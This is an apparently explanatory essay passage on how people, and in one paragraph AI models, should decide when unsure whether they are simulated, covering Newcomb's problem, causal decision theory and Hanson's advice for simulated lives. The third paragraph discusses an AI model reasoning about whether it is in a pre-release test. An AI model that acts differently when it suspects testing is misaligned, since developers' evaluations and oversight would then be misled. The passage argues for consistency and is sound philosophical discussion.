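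*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends the causal answer whether the predictor uses statistics or simulates the chooser. If the predictor uses only statistical patterns in people's backgrounds, nobody is inside a simulation and the chooser should take both boxes. Neal argues that nearly perfect predictions would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that they were not the real one. A chooser who could be either should then take one box. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, the chooser may do best by deciding at random.

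Uncertainty about being simulated does not always lead causal decision theory to the best policy. Cooper and colleagues' method requires the predictor's response to change smoothly with the chooser's policy. It can fail if, for instance, the predictor reacts quite differently to someone who is certain to take one box and someone who is 99 per cent likely to. Even where the method works, causal decision theory may accept other policies as well as the best one. In one of their examples, involving twins who reason alike, it also accepts the worst.

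A developer who tests an AI model in a simulation before deciding whether to release it is in a position similar to the predictor's. The model's commands may have no direct effect outside the test, but its choices can still affect what the developer later lets it do. A model that expects to behave the same way in tests and in real use therefore has a reason to judge its policy by the results in real use, even when it thinks it is probably in a test.

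### Advice for people who may be simulated

*How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001) reaches a conclusion almost opposite to "treat it as real". Robin Hanson, an economist, starts from the same principle as the cost calculation, that people should weigh an action's consequences across all the worlds they may be living in. He argues that if some of those worlds are simulations, people should behave somewhat differently than if they were sure their world was real.

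In his example, somebody in the future simulates a party at the turn of the millennium so that they can attend it. The simulation may include only the people in the building and may stop when the visitor gets bored. A simulated guest who wants to go on living should keep the party lively and discourage people from leaving. Saving for retirement would be pointless, and so would helping the poor in Ethiopia, who would not be simulated.

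Nobody knows that they are at such a party, so Hanson looks for advice that would hold across many kinds of simulation:

- Live more for today, because many simulations may end early.
- Care less about distant people, because simple programs may be playing them.
- Be entertaining and take part in important events, because simulators may keep the people and scenes that interest them.
- Keep famous people happy, because visitors may be playing them.
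- Make the world look likely to become rich, because the simulators' own history led to a rich civilization.

The advice depends heavily on what the simulators want. Hal Finney raised this objection in an exchange that Hanson (2001) continued in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*. Mark Walker, whom Hanson answered two days later, pointed out that experimenters might want to study people who do not suspect they are in a simulation, and might shut it down if those people became suspicious. Acting as if the world were real would then be safest. If simulators who like drama and simulators who dislike it are equally common, their effects on the best decision could cancel out. Hanson bases his guesses on the simulations people make today, many of them for entertainment, but accepts that future simulators may have other tastes.

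Nick Bostrom, whose argument prompted Hanson's essay, told New Scientist (2002) that anyone who changed their life because of it would be "a mad loony". Hanson's principle is sounder than this suggests, but it usually justifies only small changes. Chalmers's estimates imply at least a 2.5 per cent chance that we live in a small simulation. If the chance is 2.5 per cent, and distant people in such a simulation have no feelings, a donation to famine relief does on average 97.5 per cent as much good as it would if everyone were certainly real, and few people calculate their donations finely enough for that difference to matter.

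The effect is larger for someone who thinks they are very probably simulated, but their choice may also be linked to a real person's. A faithful simulation of the past would contain copies of people who once lived. Suppose a donor who lives among real people has 99 simulated copies, each surrounded by people without feelings. All 100 read Hanson's essay and reason alike. If they all stop giving, the original leaves real people hungry. Even counting what giving costs every copy, giving is the better policy as long as a real donation does more than 100 times as much good as one donor keeping the money.
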